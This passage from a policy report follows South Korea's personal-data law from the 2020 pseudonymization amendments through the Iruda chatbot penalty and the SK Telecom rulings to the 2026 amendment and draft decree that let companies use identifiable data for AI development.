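The final decree turned the four conditions into factors for companies to weigh together. It dropped the word "substantial" and the reference to other people's interests, and let companies choose safeguards other than pseudonymization. Companies could also take combined data away without first showing that they could not use the matching agency's premises. The agency had to approve the release of data that met the published criteria. The Interior Ministry said that private companies could become matching agencies, and in November Samsung SDS, an information technology company, became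 one.

Industry thus won most of what it had asked for, while the civic groups had no comparable success with their request to limit research to academic work. 설 and colleagues describe the committee's meetings as an attempt at mediation but do not say which changes resulted from them, and the Regulatory Reform Committee's recommendation may have mattered more.

The amendments to PIPA and the Network Act took effect on 5 August 2020, along with most of those to the Credit Information Act. The enlarged PIPC began work the same day under its first chair, Yoon Jong-in.

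### The EU's adequacy decision

The government also hoped that strengthening the PIPC would help it obtain an "adequacy decision" from the European Commission, which would let companies transfer personal data from the EU to South Korea without special arrangements for each transfer. According to Kang and Kim, the Commission had not granted one because the PIPC lacked independence. The new decree also gave special protection to data on race and ethnicity and to biometric data used for identification, partly to meet European expectations, as 金 notes.

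The European Commission adopted the decision on 17 December 2021. It did not cover credit information held by companies supervised by the Financial Services Commission, which had remained separate from the PIPC.

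## Pseudonymized data and AI development from 2020 to 2026

From August 2020, a South Korean company could pseudonymize its customer records and use them to develop an AI system without asking anyone's permission, as long as the work counted as scientific research. One of the first projects to combine datasets under the new rules linked the National Cancer Center's lung cancer patient records to health insurance claims and Statistics Korea's death records, so that researchers could see what the patients later died of.

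That project was medical research, not AI training. The number of combinations also does not measure how much data went into AI, because a company does not need a matching agency to train a model on its own pseudonymized records.

### The chatbot Iruda

The PIPC's first major decision on AI training concerned Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old woman, which the start-up Scatter Lab released in December 2020. Scatter Lab had built it from private conversations on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service. Users of two other Scatter Lab apps had uploaded these conversations to have their relationships analyzed. The company withdrew Iruda within weeks, after complaints about offensive remarks and personal details in its replies.

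Scatter Lab trained Iruda's language model on the conversations, about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users, without removing or encrypting the names, telephone numbers and addresses in them. It also stored about 100 million sentences from the conversations, written by women in their twenties, and Iruda picked its replies from these. Iruda could therefore send a stranger a sentence exactly as someone had typed it to a partner.

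In April 2021 the PIPC ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won in penalties and fines. The apps' privacy policies mentioned "new service development," but the PIPC did not accept that people who logged in to a relationship app had agreed to the building of a chatbot or could have expected it. Scatter Lab had also posted a sample of messages that still contained names and places on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The PIPC treated this as a breach of the rule that pseudonymized data given to others must not contain identifying information.

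The 2020 rules depended on pseudonymization, which Scatter Lab had skipped. After the decision, a company that pseudonymized its chat logs properly could still argue that training AI on them was research. But free text is much harder to pseudonymize than a table, where one command can delete a whole column of names. A message may identify its writer through a nickname, a workplace or an account of a recent argument.

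### The SK Telecom case

In October 2020 a group of SK Telecom subscribers told the company to stop pseudonymizing their data. SK Telecom refused, and the subscribers sued. Under Article 28-7, they could not object once the company had pseudonymized their records.

The Seoul Central District Court ruled for the subscribers in January 2023, and the Seoul High Court upheld the ruling in December. PIPA let people demand that a controller stop processing their personal data, and the lower courts regarded pseudonymization as a form of processing. Pseudonymization was also practically the last point at which a subscriber could object.

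The Supreme Court reversed the decision in July 2025. It distinguished pseudonymization from the processing that people can ask a company to stop, because pseudonymization makes people harder to identify and so lowers the risk to their privacy. The court also thought that a right to prevent pseudonymization would defeat the Assembly's purpose in introducing pseudonymized data.

The digital rights group Open Net objected to the ruling. The court was right that a pseudonymized record is safer than a named one if the company uses both the same way, but companies usually pseudonymize customer data to do something they could not otherwise do without consent. Subscribers now have no right to object before pseudonymization and almost none afterward. The ruling removed a practical risk for developers, who no longer had to take people out of a dataset on request before pseudonymizing it.

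### Why developers wanted more

Developers still found the rules hard to use. The PIPC's guidelines came with 24 forms, and developers had to specify a project's purpose in advance and destroy the data afterward. These requirements suit a study with a final report better than a model that a company keeps retraining. If the model later made an unexpected error, the data that might explain it could be gone.

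The PIPC revised the guidelines on 31 March 2026. They now divide projects into three levels of risk, so a low-risk project no longer needs the same scrutiny as a high-risk one. Developers can widen the purpose of a project and keep data for longer. They can also check a sample of the data instead of all of it, which matters when a dataset contains millions of images. The PIPC also cut the number of forms to 10.

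These changes made pseudonymized data easier to manage but could not restore the information that pseudonymization removes. Companies had long complained that altered video, audio and images did not give good enough results, according to Shin & Kim's *Proposed Amendment to PIPA Passes National Assembly’s National Policy Committee* (2026). A self-driving system, for example, has to learn from people's posture, small movements and position relative to cars, as 방 (2026) explains in *"AI용 데이터 쉽게 활용"...특례 신설 개보위법 개정안 국회 통과* ("Easier use of data for AI"). Blurring a pedestrian's face to hide her identity also hides whether she has seen the car.

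Some companies already had permission to use such recordings under the government's "regulatory sandbox," which exempts new products from certain rules for a trial period. Developers of delivery robots and anti-phone-fraud tools could train AI on original video or voice data. But an exemption lasted two years, or four at most. The PIPC also thought that laws meant to promote industry were a weak basis for decisions about people's privacy, and wanted a permanent rule in PIPA.

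### The law of August 2026

Lawmakers from both main parties introduced bills to create such a rule, Min Byung-deok of the Democratic Party in January 2025 and Ko Dong-jin of the People Power Party in March. The Assembly's National Policy Committee merged the bills on 14 May 2026, and the full Assembly passed the merged bill on 20 August.

The law lets a controller use personal data in their original form to develop AI, even though it collected them for something else and the people concerned have not agreed. It covers improvements to existing systems as well as new ones. BKL's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026), a law firm's summary of the text, sets out three conditions, all of which the controller must meet:

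- The AI would be difficult to develop with anonymous or pseudonymized data, given the kind of information involved.
- The controller has put in place the safeguards required by presidential decree, such as a secure environment for processing the data.
- The purpose includes promoting the public interest, protecting the interests of data subjects or others, or promoting social benefit. The risk of unjustly harming anyone's interests must also be "manifestly low."

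The controller then needs a decision from the PIPC that it meets them.

The PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), an unofficial English translation of its press release, instead joins the difficulty of using pseudonymized data and the public interest with "or," as if either were enough. This looks like a translation error, because 방's report of the Korean announcement presents them as joint requirements. Kyoungsic Min's *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, an analysis for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, also treats the conditions as cumulative, but counts four because it lists low risk separately. The law offers alternatives only among the acceptable purposes.

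| Question | Pseudonymized data under the 2020 rules | Identifiable data under the 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| What may a developer use? | Coded records | Lawfully collected data in their original form |
| For what purpose? | Statistics, scientific research (commercial research included) and public-interest archiving | AI development with a public or social benefit, or one that protects people's interests |
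| Does it need approval? | Not for its own data; a designated agency must approve the release of combined data | Yes, from the PIPC for each project |
| May it give the data to another company? | Yes, without identifying information | The law covers only use; BKL advises separate legal analysis for sharing |

The new law contains a public-benefit test like the one civic groups wanted for research in 2020, but it applies to far more revealing data. The test may not exclude many commercial projects. BKL advises companies to present more than technical improvement or efficiency, and suggests citing user protection, lower social costs and better accessibility. Most developers could probably claim at least one of these benefits. The requirement that the risk be manifestly low may prove stricter, depending on how the PIPC applies it.

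### How a company would apply

Suppose a company runs delivery robots in Seoul and has lawfully filmed the streets so that the robots can steer. One camera records Kim Minji glancing over her shoulder and stepping off the curb. The company now wants to use this footage to train a model that predicts when pedestrians will cross.

The company first has to explain why blurred video will not work, and can point out that the model needs to see where people are looking. It can describe fewer collisions as a public benefit, and argue that the risk to Kim is low because the model predicts movement and does not identify anyone. That argument would be much harder to make if the company wanted the robots to recognize former customers in the street.

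The application must also cover the type, amount and sensitivity of the data, how long the company will keep them, who can see them and whether they will leave the country, according to 장 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] AI 개인정보 특례 내년 3월 시행…기업들, 데이터 관리체계 손질해야* ("Companies need to overhaul their data management"). For projects that meet criteria in the decree, the company must submit a risk assessment before the PIPC decides. The criteria will include whether the data contain sensitive information or national identifiers and how seriously the project could affect people.

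A project must carry a manifestly low risk to qualify, but the law also provides for projects risky enough to need a special assessment. These requirements are consistent if the PIPC judges the risk that remains after the safeguards are applied. Whether a project qualifies would then depend largely on how well those safeguards work.

방 reports that the PIPC will decide on a new kind of application within 30 days, or within 15 if it has already dealt with a similar one. It can attach conditions and must determine which of PIPA's ordinary protections will not apply to the project. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee added wording to clarify that approval does not waive all of them. For the robot company, the PIPC might waive the ban on using video for a new purpose but keep the restrictions on foreign contractors processing it. It can also waive the rules on sensitive data and on resident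 registration numbers, the identifiers at the center of the prescription-data case.

The faster route for similar projects will save companies work, but similar projects may not carry similar risks. Under the law, similarity depends on the AI technologies or services. Two robot companies might train the same model when only one also holds a list of customers' faces and addresses.

After approval, the company must state the purpose and type of use in its privacy policy. The PIPC must publish the applicant's name, the main points it reviewed and a summary of any risk assessment. Kim could therefore find out that the company was training AI on its street videos, but not that she appeared in one of them.

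Kim might also have more rights than she would if the data were pseudonymized. In Shin & Kim's account of the May bill, the protections that the PIPC can set aside do not include the rights to see one's data, have it deleted or stop its processing. If the promulgated law has the same list, Kim could at least ask the company to leave out her video, whereas SK Telecom's subscribers could not stop SK Telecom from pseudonymizing their records. However, PIPA lets controllers refuse such requests in some circumstances, and a company might argue that the PIPC's approval is one of them.

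The PIPC must regularly check that companies follow the terms of their approval, and it can demand documents. It must stop all processing under an approval if the company obtained the approval dishonestly, no longer meets the legal requirements or breaks a condition. It must also do so if the company does not start within six months without good reason, or if a major change makes the project's purpose clearly impossible to achieve. But the company may already have trained its model by then, and stopping further use of the videos does not remove what the model has learned from them.

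### The dispute over the PIPC's role

Lee (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI personal-data carve-out faces pushback ahead of expected passage* that civic groups were still trying to stop the bill a week before the vote. These groups had won protection for pseudonymized data at the hackathons eight years earlier, and the Assembly was about to let companies use personal data for AI development without pseudonymizing it.

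The PIPC responded that the law combined wider data use with closer supervision, pointing to the safeguards, the risk assessments and its own review of every application. Its chairperson, Song Kyung-hee, called the law a reasonable way to expand the use of personal data at a time when progress in AI determines national competitiveness.

Min, whose analysis appeared before the final vote, accepts that the law addresses a real shortage of training data but questions this reliance on the regulator. Min argues that the law could have held companies accountable within enforceable limits but instead transfers the decision to the PIPC, which raises the question of who oversees the PIPC. Shin & Kim describe the result as a "de facto permission regime."

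Under the 2020 rules, a company decides for itself whether its work is scientific research, and outsiders may never hear of it. Case-by-case approval improves on this because a regulator can reject a weak application before anyone uses the data. But the PIPC also promoted this law and has promised to help companies bring AI products to market quickly. Outsiders will need the published summaries to judge whether it is applying the conditions strictly.

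### Promulgation and the draft decree

The government promulgated the law on 8 September 2026 as Act No. 21910, and it takes effect on 9 March 2027. According to 장, officials tidied some wording before promulgation but did not change the substance.

The Assembly again left many details to a presidential decree. The PIPC published a draft on 23 November and is accepting comments until 4 January 2027 (이, 2026, *개인정보위, AI 개발 특례 시행령 입법예고…안전조치·심의절차 구체화* ["Safeguards and review procedures set out"]).

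The draft would require companies to appoint someone responsible for the data and to destroy it once they no longer need it, according to 박 (2026), *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정…필요성 소멸 시 정보 파기해야* ("Companies must appoint a responsible person"). Developers of technology that poses a high risk to privacy would have to assess the dangers beforehand and strictly control who can see and use the data, according to a follow-up article by 박 (2026), *AI 개발에 개인정보 활용 길 열려… 개인정보위, 개정 시행령 입법 예고* ("The way opens for using personal data in AI development").

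The duty to destroy data may revive an old complaint, because a company that retrains its model every month could argue that it always needs the original videos, while the PIPC might decide that the need ends once the first version works. Industry persuaded the government to relax much of the draft decree during the 2020 consultation, and companies have until January to seek changes again.
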